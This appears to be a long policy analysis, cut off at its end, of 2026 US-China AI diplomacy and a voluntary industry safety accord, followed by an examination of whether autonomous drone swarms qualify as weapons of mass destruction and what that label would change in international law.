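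The Security Council is the UN body that can impose obligations on every state, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto its decisions. Altman and Amodei briefed the council on 23 September 2026 and warned, the Associated Press reported, that AI could be a risk to all, but the briefing created no obligations. A resolution to limit advanced AI could pass only if neither the United States nor China, the two countries that lead in developing it, vetoed it. Their statements to each other are therefore more informative than the briefing.

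### The White House accord

Six days after the briefing, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general, including today's systems, "super intelligence" or SI, so an official who uses the phrase may mean something much less powerful than the superintelligence that campaigners want to ban.

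Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor what its models can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and ensure that they do not break into systems unintentionally, a clause that closely matches the events of the summer. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. A committee of the company's board will receive the reports and ensure that any problems are fixed.

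Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it specifies no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits that measured different things. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards. A company could satisfy all four layers of the accord while improving its models as fast as it liked, which may explain why a president opposed to slowing down was willing to sign.

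Amodei was more positive, writing that the accord advocates steps similar to his own first step. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If Congress did so, it would have a list of duties that the main American developers have already publicly accepted.

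### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping held a three-day summit in Washington in late September 2026 and agreed on a channel for their governments to alert each other to AI incidents. They also agreed to hold regular discussions of AI's risks and benefits, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

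An incident channel resembles the hotlines of the Cold War, which let leaders explain an accident before the other side took it for an attack. It could help if a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese network, or the reverse. But InfoCom noted that the White House had announced no starting date, and that the two governments had not settled which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share. In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither the channel nor the dialogue restricts which AI systems anyone may build.

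Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told the television channel CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human control of military AI. He described the agreement in three ways, which Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, quotes:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
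- No major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

These rules differ greatly. The first would cover every choice of target, and would forbid a ship's automatic gun from firing at an incoming missile on its own. Both countries' navies have such guns and are unlikely to give them up. The last would allow a general to order an offensive and then release ten thousand drones to find their own targets. Almost every autonomous weapon under discussion in Geneva would be lawful under the last rule and forbidden under the first. The effect of the middle rule depends on what counts as "major".

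No written text settles what the United States and China agreed. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in the statements released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This wording is broader than Bessent's account and does not mention weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding is not legally binding, and it is so vague that either government would find it hard to accuse the other of breaking it.

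Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that governments need to define which decisions humans must continue to make. Otherwise, he said, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then be involved in each decision but contribute very little to it.

Xi and President Joe Biden had reached a narrower and firmer understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House put this in a written statement and that the official Chinese summary echoed it. It was not a treaty either, but a nuclear launch is easy to identify, and neither country gives up anything it wants by keeping a person in charge of one.

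Trump's language softened between September and November. Before the Washington summit he said he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is". After the Shenzhen summit he spoke of "joint guardrails" and told a reporter that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. At Shenzhen he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These remarks need not conflict, because two countries could agree on modest rules without a global body. But they suggest that he would reject the independent international institution that the Red Lines signatories want.

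### The reasons for not slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown often doubt the danger itself. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that Trump had dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax". A more careful doubt is about the cause of the July hacks. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, leaves open whether they came from technology that nobody can control or from ordinary negligence across the industry. If negligence was the cause, companies could improve their security and carry on at the same speed. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he replies that similar, less severe incidents have occurred at other companies, including his own, and that the next swarm will be more capable. His forecast of six to twelve months is a personal judgement with no published calculation. This doubt is a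 much stronger argument against a ban on superintelligence, which would give up a great deal if the danger were imaginary, than against the employees' request, since building unnecessary tools would waste only some money and effort.

Delay also does harm, a point Amodei makes against his own position. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, and those cures came a year or two later, many people would die who could have been saved. The Future of Life Institute answers that AI tools can help solve pressing problems without superintelligence. The strength of that answer depends on whether tools below the forbidden level could find the cures nearly as fast, which nobody yet knows.

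Some critics ask who would hold the power to slow AI development. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had already asked for governments to have the authority to block dangerous models. The Decoder noted that the essay presents the state both as a legitimate protector and as a possible instrument of tyranny. Officials with that authority could also use it to block a model made by the government's critics. Amodei shares some of this concern, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he suggested banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. This ban would protect a country's own citizens from such weapons but still allow its army to use them abroad.

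The companies might gain power too. Alberto thinks two American firms, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate progress, and a limit on speed could help them stay ahead. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* adds that Anthropic has taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public, so its reputation for caution has commercial value. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". These interests are a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to write the rules, though they don't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger. The rules particularly affect developers who publish their models for anyone to download, because an evaluator in an office cannot follow a copy that a stranger has downloaded and altered. Willison notes that Anthropic was absent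 from a letter defending such open models, although the company says it has never wanted to ban them.

The objection that matters most to governments is that they would lose their lead. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said after Shenzhen. In September he had said that the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", or two years by some accounts, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei wants to gain a year or two for safety research. If Trump's figures are right and only American companies slowed down by that much, they would lose most or all of their lead.

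Amodei knows this and wants to protect the lead while the companies slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger protection against the theft of models. In a separate paper on how the competition might look in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead, and that they have an advantage in computing power partly because of such export controls. If the controls hold China back, American companies can slow down without losing their lead.

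The US chip restrictions also make it harder to bring China into an agreement. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China threatened countermeasures that same week. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why China should promise to slow down when it is already behind and the United States keeps it from buying the best chips.

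Anthropic has described a pause that might meet this objection. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai explains that the pause would apply only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions, with effective verification, and infers that both the United States and China would have to take part. Each country would then keep its relative position, and neither would have to take the other's word. But verification would require each country to let the other see some of what its laboratories are doing. Trump ruled that out in September, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

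## Why some experts count autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

The UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction includes new weapons only if their destructive effect is comparable to that of the weapons it lists. The best-known arguments that some autonomous weapons qualify come from Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn. Russell, a computer scientist, argues in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) that if no weapon needs its own human operator, a few people can launch as many as they can buy. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study published by a US Air Force research centre, Kallenborn argues that armed swarms would cause indiscriminate harm because swarms that choose their own targets cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Russell is worried about weapons that pick out their victims accurately, so evidence of accuracy could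 support his argument while weakening Kallenborn's.

### Russell's argument from scale

Russell took up the subject in 2013, when Human Rights Watch asked him to support a campaign against killer robots. The organisation worried mainly about mistakes, such as a robot shooting a child holding a toy gun. Russell came to think this emphasis on accidents was a strategic error. He also doubted that moral appeals would sway governments that distrust one another's morals. When he addressed the experts at the CCW talks in Geneva in 2015, he appealed to national self-interest instead.

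A weapon that selects its own targets doesn't need people to operate it, as tanks, attack helicopters and piloted drones do. It can therefore be much smaller and cheaper, and because nobody has to supervise it after launch, someone who owned a million could send them all out at once. Russell concludes that autonomous weapons will end up as "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". By "selective" he means that the owner could choose to kill only men of fighting age, for example, or the members of one ethnic group. He points out that everyone knows when a country has used an atomic bomb, whereas a war with small autonomous weapons could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without anyone crossing an obvious line.

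Russell thinks the United States has accepted this reasoning before. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would be a cheap and widespread means of extermination. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that they would make the country less safe and renounced them in 1969. A rich power has little to gain from a weapon that lets poorer enemies kill on the same scale. But Nixon's army hardly needed biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, whereas armies have found drones extremely useful.

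In July 2015 Russell and other researchers took the case to the public in an open letter released by the Future of Life Institute. It asked for an international ban on offensive autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control, which would still have allowed ships to shoot down missiles automatically. About 1,500 people had signed when it came out and more than 17,000 a week later, according to Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an invited essay from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Russell gives later totals of 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 others. The essay predicted that wars between autonomous weapons would be unpredictable and would probably end in mass destruction, but it did not use Russell's calculation or estimate how many people might die.

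Russell then helped to make *Slaughterbots*, a short film that premiered at the CCW meeting in November 2017. In the film, a fictional manufacturer advertises tiny drones that recognise faces, and unknown attackers use them against politicians and students. The manufacturer claims that $25 million worth of them could wipe out half a city, as Kallenborn recalls in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. By the end of 2018 the film had more than 70 million views. Some of Russell's colleagues thought the sales pitch was real, and the Russian ambassador angrily told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. The film made the idea famous, but it is not evidence of what such weapons could do, and Russell calls his scenario speculative.

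An army can already kill more people by using more bombs, as the fire-bombing of Tokyo showed, or by buying more piloted drones and training more pilots, so autonomy makes the most difference to someone who has money but no army. Mass killing has usually needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom might refuse or reveal the plan, and Russell's weapons would need far fewer people.

Still, the operator is only one limit on an attack. Someone also has to manufacture, store, move and maintain the weapons. Kallenborn says in a later book chapter, *Swarming Drones*, that swarms need a strong industrial base to sustain them, and in 2020 he expected only states with advanced militaries to build sophisticated ones in the near term. A small group would therefore have to find a seller. This makes Russell's argument much more convincing for states, and for groups they supply, than for a few individuals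 acting alone.

The argument from scale applies mainly to small, cheap weapons, because no one could afford millions of submarines. In late 2019 Russell met with supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons at the house of the physicist Max Tegmark, where they considered banning those below a certain weight and explosive charge. Their model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Such a rule would let the major powers keep their autonomous tanks, submarines and fighter aircraft. Russell thinks it would be better than nothing, but he fears that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pushing against the size limit.

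### Kallenborn's definition and tests

Kallenborn defines a drone swarm as a group of drones that share an objective and change their behaviour according to what they communicate to one another. A thousand drones, each flown by its own pilot, are not a true swarm under this definition. The thousand or so drones that drew pictures at the 2018 Winter Olympics were not one either, because each followed a program written in advance.

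Among drone swarms, Kallenborn counts only the "armed, fully autonomous drone swarm" as a weapon of mass destruction. Its members carry weapons, move by themselves and select their own targets. Movement matters because it takes the weapon beyond the places its owner has chosen. A gun turret on the border between the two Koreas can select targets, but it stays where soldiers put it. Kallenborn writes that a similar turret on the Antarctic ice would threaten almost nobody unless someone gave it wheels and it moved into a research station.

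Kallenborn's category is narrower than Russell's. A million weapons that select their own targets but never communicate would fit Russell's description, but they would not be a swarm under Kallenborn's definition, so a rule that used that definition might not cover them.

Kallenborn found existing definitions of weapons of mass destruction of little help. The researcher Seth Carus had counted twenty definitions in use by the American government alone. Some list types of weapon without explaining what they have in common, while others define them by effect and so include hijacked airliners. Kallenborn also rejects the UN's clause covering weapons of comparable destructive effect. Assassins have used the poison ricin to kill one person at a time, so on his reading even a handgun is comparable to a chemical weapon. That reading is uncharitable, since the clause could equally refer to the effects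 of chemical weapons when an army uses them in quantity. But it shows that the clause needs an agreed threshold of harm, which the UN never set.

He therefore asks how people distinguish these weapons from conventional ones in practice, and arrives at three tests.

- **Degree of harm.** Swarms pass, because their owner can add drones until they exceed any threshold. Kallenborn concedes that they are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction and that there was no attack by a true swarm from which to judge.
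- **Morality.** A weapon fails morally if its users cannot keep it from harming civilians, as with a gas that drifts on the wind. Kallenborn thinks armed fully autonomous swarms belong with such weapons for now, but that swarms whose targets people choose do not.
- **Method of action.** Poison, disease and radiation harm people in unusual ways, may go on doing so after the attack, and call for special defences such as vaccines. Swarms carry ordinary guns and explosives, so they are not distinctive in this respect.

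He concludes that autonomous swarms qualify, although they meet only two of the three tests. He gives no rule for how many a weapon must meet, but the weapons already on the list don't meet all three either. By his own account, radiological weapons do not easily cause mass casualties. The test of harm is the weaker part of his case, because almost any weapon passes it if its owner may have as many as needed. The distinction between swarms and artillery therefore rests mostly on the moral test.

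Kallenborn's conclusion also depends on whether anyone will build such swarms. He thinks size will push armies towards full autonomy, because a few people can't follow what thousands of drones are seeing, and hiring an operator for each would cancel the savings. Autonomous drones also react faster and keep working if the enemy kills the operator. On the other side, commanders fear that a swarm might attack their own troops or stray into a neutral country. He considers its emergence plausible, which is a modest claim. (He also thought, mistakenly, that the Pentagon's directive effectively disallowed such swarms.)

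### Whether a swarm can tell soldiers from civilians

To choose a lawful target, software must tell a rifle from a rake, perhaps in rain or through leaves, and also judge whether the person may lawfully be attacked. Kallenborn notes that someone with a rifle may be a farmer, and that a soldier may be too badly wounded to fight. He cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who in 2012 expected that within fifty years machines would be able to make such distinctions only to a limited degree and in narrow circumstances.

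Another roboticist, Ronald Arkin, believes robots may eventually do better than people. Robots feel no fear or anger, can combine information from many sensors quickly, and can hold their fire because nobody dies if the enemy destroys them. Kallenborn answers that a lack of emotion helps only if the machine's judgement is nearly as good as a person's. He also doubts that robots would hold their fire more than soldiers do, because they are valuable equipment. This second point is hard to reconcile with the rest of his study, where he explains that a swarm can overwhelm defences because its drones are disposable.

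The difficulty also depends on where the weapon is. On the open sea there are no trees or buildings to hide a ship, and a warship looks different from a fishing boat. Kallenborn accepts that an autonomous weapon is unlikely to kill civilians where there are hardly any. His description of these swarms as "inherently indiscriminate" is therefore too strong, because better software or use on an empty stretch of ocean could remove the problem, whereas nerve gas remains a chemical weapon wherever an army uses it.

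American and British delegates in Geneva have argued that automatic target identification can reduce the risk to civilians. Russell doesn't deny that software could become more accurate than people, but he says the delegates are assuming that armies will use autonomous weapons as they now use piloted drones. If more groups use them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even though each attack is more precise. For example, if each attack killed half as many civilians but there were three times as many attacks, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

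Precision also does not protect civilians if they are the target. Software may well learn to recognise men, or visible signs of ethnicity, long before it can judge whether a man is a combatant. Russell and Kallenborn can therefore both be right about the same weapon, which could be selective enough to massacre a chosen group but too poor at telling combatants from civilians to be used lawfully in battle. Kallenborn similarly warns that such swarms might attract governments intent on genocide.

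In a 2021 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Kallenborn writes that even if a well-tested weapon attacked the wrong target only 0.1 per cent of the time, the risk would be substantial across thousands of drones. The same is true of thousands of separate weapons or shells, but a swarm adds the danger that one drone's error may spread to the others through their communications. A swarm could also suffer what he calls "emergent error", where many small inaccuracies lead the group to a mistake that no single drone would have made.

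Suppose an army launches 10,000 drones. If each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target, the army should expect about ten wrong attacks. If one shared error has a 0.1 per cent chance of misleading every drone, the average is still ten, but either no drones attack the wrong target or all 10,000 do. A commander could plan for ten errors but would have no good way to plan for 10,000. Communication between drones may also prevent errors, because drones that compare what they see could overrule one with a faulty camera. Kallenborn gives no observed case of an error spreading through an armed swarm, so how often this would happen is unknown.

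There is better evidence for a related problem, which is that drones carrying the same model may all make the same mistake even if they never communicate. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI systems often perform much worse when conditions differ from their training data, sometimes in ways a person would consider irrelevant. For example, a model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. The danger of shared errors therefore applies to Russell's separate weapons as well as to Kallenborn's swarms.

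Indiscriminate harm alone would not make something a weapon of mass destruction. Governments treat land mines as conventional weapons, even though mines harm soldiers and civilians alike. Kallenborn must therefore also argue that drone swarms could cause mass casualties, which requires showing that enough drones would reach their targets.

### How much depends on defences

The following calculation is purely illustrative:

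expected deaths = weapons launched × share that get through × deaths per arrival

Suppose half the weapons launched get through, and each one that does causes 0.4 deaths on average. Each weapon launched then causes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 expected deaths, so an attacker would need 5,000 weapons to cause 1,000 expected deaths. If defences reduce the share that gets through from 0.5 to 0.05, each weapon launched causes 0.02 expected deaths, and the attacker would need 50,000 of the same weapons, ten times as many.

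In his 2021 article, Kallenborn wrote that a swarm would need only 39,000 armed drones to match the harm at Nagasaki, where low estimates put deaths at about 39,000, and that fewer might be enough if each could harm several people. The figure of 39,000 drones assumes that every drone arrives and kills one person. With the shares in the example, the attacker would need 195,000 drones against the weaker defence and 1.95 million against the stronger one. The second number is close to the roughly two million drones Ukraine produced in 2024. A large industrial state could make that many, but launching them at one city would be harder.

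The formula treats the share of drones that get through as fixed, but in practice it changes as both sides adapt. A growing share gets through when defenders run out of ammunition, which is why attackers want large numbers. But defenders have many options. Kallenborn cites a count of 537 products for countering flying drones, and mentions nets, lasers, machine guns and jamming. He also cites a simulated attack on an American destroyer in which far fewer drones hit the ship when it used jamming. Jamming is less effective against autonomous drones, because a drone that needs no radio link keeps flying when jammed. Most cities have few of these defences. Felix Choussat (2026), in *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, argues that drones can threaten civilians well before they are good enough to destroy defended military targets. He may be right about the lower technical standard, but a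 government that saw the threat coming could protect at least some of its cities.

Kallenborn rates swarms against the uses that states and terrorists have found for weapons of mass destruction:

| Role | Kallenborn's finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Killing large numbers of people | Strong, especially if the victims have no protection | The user can add more drones |
| Deterring another state | Possible, but weaker than nuclear weapons | Defences make the threat less reliable |
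| Assassination | Mostly weak | A swarm is easy to see and hear |
| Keeping an enemy out of an area | Depends on circumstances | Drones run out of power and suffer in bad weather |

Swarms can still count as weapons of mass destruction even if defences reduce the deaths they cause, since masks and protective suits also reduce deaths from gas. But Kallenborn thinks defences against swarms are more numerous and easier to obtain than defences against chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A swarm would therefore be a poor substitute for a nuclear bomb for a state that wanted to frighten a nuclear power.

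No swarm comes near the effect of a large nuclear explosion, and Kallenborn accepts that swarms cannot match most major nuclear weapons. In 2021 he likened them to chemical weapons, to biological weapons that do not spread from person to person, and potentially to low-yield nuclear weapons, according to START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a notice of his talk at a terrorism research centre. The UN's clause covers weapons comparable to any on its list, so matching the weaker ones is enough. Chemical weapons caused about 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, including some 90,000 deaths, but this took whole armies several years. A very large swarm might well cause comparable harm, but so did conventional bombing. The possible death toll is therefore a reason to pay attention to swarms, but it does not explain why they belong on the list when bombers are not on it.

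Kallenborn suggests that governments score each swarm on its number of armed drones and the power of their weapons, ignoring the enemy's defences. A swarm would then stay in the same category even if the enemy added defences such as nets. Governments would still have to agree on the score at which a swarm becomes a weapon of mass destruction, and he does not propose one. Without that threshold, no one could be certain whether the label's legal consequences applied to a particular swarm.

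### The record in Libya and Ukraine

A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu drone the year before. According to Russell, the drones autonomously attacked retreating fighters, whom they "hunted down and remotely engaged". This phrase doesn't establish that software rather than a person chose the targets, or that anyone died. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Kargu among deployed AI-enabled weapons, along with the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Saker Scout. But a weapon with an autonomous mode may also have one in which a person approves each attack, so its deployment doesn't show which mode the army used.

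In June 2026 the drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* that a Ukrainian unit had tested ten autonomous drones about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones had no link to an operator and attacked what they found in a chosen area. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, in an account reprinted in Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026). HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* (2026) adds that the unit sent piloted drones to look afterwards, and that Kokhanovskyy listed a couple of soldiers and a truck among the targets. Nobody had filmed the attacks, so the deaths were inferred from what was seen later. Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but did not supervise the test.

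The German report *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (ntv, 2026) presents the deaths as an allegation in its headline, which seems right for an unconfirmed story from a manufacturer. If the story is accurate, the software did not distinguish civilians from soldiers, and the unit relied on there being no civilians in the area. This is the kind of weapon Kallenborn describes, though on a tiny scale and with no reported communication between the drones. Kokhanovskyy said the test was never repeated more widely, and sources at the same press event said Ukraine's government forbids using AI in the final stage of an attack.

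On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news report that draws on *The New York Times*, says that the drone was heading for the station when it crashed into a wall, and that its debris killed them. Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. According to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, they think people sent the drone to the area and its software then chose a target, most likely some propane tanks.

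The investigators found Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage of this and other drones, and noticed that communication antennas were missing. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the minicomputer is not on sale in Russia but is available from resellers. Without an antenna, nobody could have steered the drone in its last moments, but it is unclear whether Russian operators had marked those particular tanks beforehand or had told the software to find any fuel tank. The computer alone doesn't show which they did, because Ukrainian intelligence thinks another Russian drone uses a similar one to navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals. The software on board might, but the published accounts rely on the conclusions of one side in the war. The deaths are not in doubt, but if the Norwegian account is right, they happened because the drone hit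 a wall, not because it mistook a civilian for a soldier.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no full autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. The think tank's March 2025 report drew on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, and predates the Zaporizhzhia strike and Kokhanovskyy's account by more than a year. It described AI that performs parts of the task. Automatic guidance over the last stretch of flight, for example, raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, though a person still picks the target. The improvement matters for the argument from scale because one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine.

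People still seem to do most of the killing by drone in the Ukraine war by remote control. Choussat writes that drones cause 80 per cent of casualties in the war. He gives no source for the figure, which may include the wounded. Ukraine bought only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of that year's production, and those may not have been able to choose targets. No published count separates deaths in piloted attacks from deaths in autonomous ones, and the proportion caused by autonomous attacks may have changed since 2024. But the war has already shown that states can kill very large numbers of people with piloted drones if they have enough pilots and time. Russell claims that autonomy would remove the need for pilots.

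There is even less evidence on the use of swarms. Israel used a swarm against Hamas in May 2021, which Kallenborn calls the first use by a state in combat. According to Modern War Institute's *Swarm Clouds on the Horizon*, the drones searched for targets and passed the information to the Israeli army, so on the available evidence this was not an armed, fully autonomous swarm. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Ukraine has begun to deploy AI-powered swarms. But two specialists wrote in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, that they had interviewed at least a hundred experts and seen no evidence of true swarming anywhere. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because they do not count a hundred drones under one person's control, or drones that follow a leader, as a swarm.

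## What the label "weapon of mass destruction" would change in law

If governments agreed that a large armed, fully autonomous drone swarm is a weapon of mass destruction, most of the law on such weapons would still not apply to it. Each treaty, resolution and statute has its own wording, and no court or agency keeps a master list that every treaty follows. The label therefore matters only where the wording could cover a new weapon. The treaties on outer space and the seabed could, but the rules with more force name nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so governments would have to amend them or write new ones.

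### The UN definition

The UN's 1948 definition comes from the first resolution of the Commission for Conventional Armaments, a body under the Security Council, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979). The commission was defining the scope of its own work, so the definition does not bind states. The General Assembly repeated the definition in 1977, but it can only make recommendations on disarmament.

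Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser to the commission, had proposed defining these weapons by effect alone. According to Time's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date*, his definition would have covered any invention that could kill and destroy "on the scale of a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake". A big enough swarm would meet this definition, and so would the bombers that burned Tokyo. The commission adopted wording that defines new weapons by comparison with those already listed, without settling who makes the comparison.

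Adding a weapon to the list of weapons of mass destruction does not make it illegal. Radioactive material weapons have been on the list since 1948, yet no treaty is devoted to banning them. In December 2023 the General Assembly considered a new resolution, "Prohibiting the use of radiological weapons", according to a United Nations account of the session. Swarms could also go decades without a dedicated treaty after being added to the list.

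The nearest thing to a procedure for adding a weapon is a resolution on new types of weapons of mass destruction, which the UN General Assembly passes every few years. It asks the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body of 65 states in Geneva, to watch for new types and recommend talks on any it identifies. The General Assembly's *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (2017) records a vote of 180 to 3. In November 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the latest version with 177 states in favour, according to the Belarusian foreign ministry, quoted in SB News' *UN adopted Belarus' resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*. China and Russia were among the sponsors, but this does not mean they accept that swarms are such a weapon. Either could block a recommendation, because the conference decides by consensus. The conference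 has not completed a treaty since 1996.

### Outer space and the seabed

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its parties to put "nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" in orbit or to station them in space in any other way. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids its parties to place "any nuclear weapons or any other types of weapons of mass destruction" on the ocean floor. Neither treaty defines the term.

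The lawyer Jimena Viveros Álvarez, in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, argues that both treaties would apply to swarms immediately if swarms were labeled weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn (2020) argues much the same in *In Defense of 'WMD'*. They are right that neither treaty would need amending. But the parties to a treaty decide what its words mean, so a label adopted by scholars or even the General Assembly would extend the treaties to swarms only as far as those parties accepted it.

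The extra restriction would also be small. The Outer Space Treaty already bars all weapons tests and military bases on the Moon, so the label would matter mainly in orbit, where conventional weapons are still lawful. A swarm there would consist of armed satellites that would probably attack other satellites, which is hard to compare with the effect of an atomic bomb. Many states oppose wider limits on weapons in space. In 2025 the Assembly's resolution on "No first placement of weapons in outer space" passed by 123 votes to 52, according to the United Nations.

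The label would rule out a container on the seabed that released thousands of armed drones, unless it lay within 12 nautical miles of the owner's coast. A submarine could still launch the same drones. Neither treaty would affect a swarm on land or in the air, where armies now use most of their drones.

Kallenborn thinks swarms could be useful in both places because they need no life support. He recognises that a state might leave a treaty to keep its swarms, which would also free it to put nuclear weapons there. He suggests that accepting limits on swarms may be necessary to prevent this. A state that wanted such swarms would more likely stay in the treaty and deny that they are weapons of mass destruction.

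### Rules that name their weapons

Both writers also cite UN Security Council *Resolution 1540 (2004)*. The council declared the spread of these weapons a threat to peace, which, as Chatham House explains, allowed it to make the resolution binding on every state under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. States must refuse all support to armed groups that seek the weapons, make it a crime for such groups to acquire them, and control exports and related materials.

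But these duties cover only "nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery". The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" appears in the preamble but in none of the binding paragraphs. Datan (2005) noted in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the resolution does not use the phrase "in any operational sense". The resolution mentions unmanned systems once, in a footnote on means of delivery, and covers only those "specially designed" to carry one of the three named kinds of weapon. The duties therefore apply to a drone built to spray nerve agent but not to ten thousand drones carrying grenades, even if governments call those drones weapons of mass destruction.

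The Security Council could extend the same duties to swarms without a treaty, by passing a new resolution with nine votes and no veto. Such a resolution would address Russell's fear that small groups will buy weapons that need no operators. In Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, Kallenborn warns that students could build a simple autonomous weapon as a classroom project. But customs officers would struggle to enforce the resolution, because farmers and film crews buy drones with the same motors, cameras and chips. Resolution 1540 is aimed at groups that no state controls, so a copy of it would let armies keep their swarms.

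The label would change nothing under the main treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies to "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", the Chemical Weapons Convention to toxic chemicals and the devices that release them, and the Biological Weapons Convention to germs and toxins. A swarm that carries ordinary explosives is none of these, so neither the chemical weapons inspectors in The Hague nor the International Atomic Energy Agency would gain the right to inspect it. The guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of exporting states, use the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" but define it in brackets as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would need a new treaty to forbid states to build, own or sell swarms, or to send inspectors to check.

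### American criminal law

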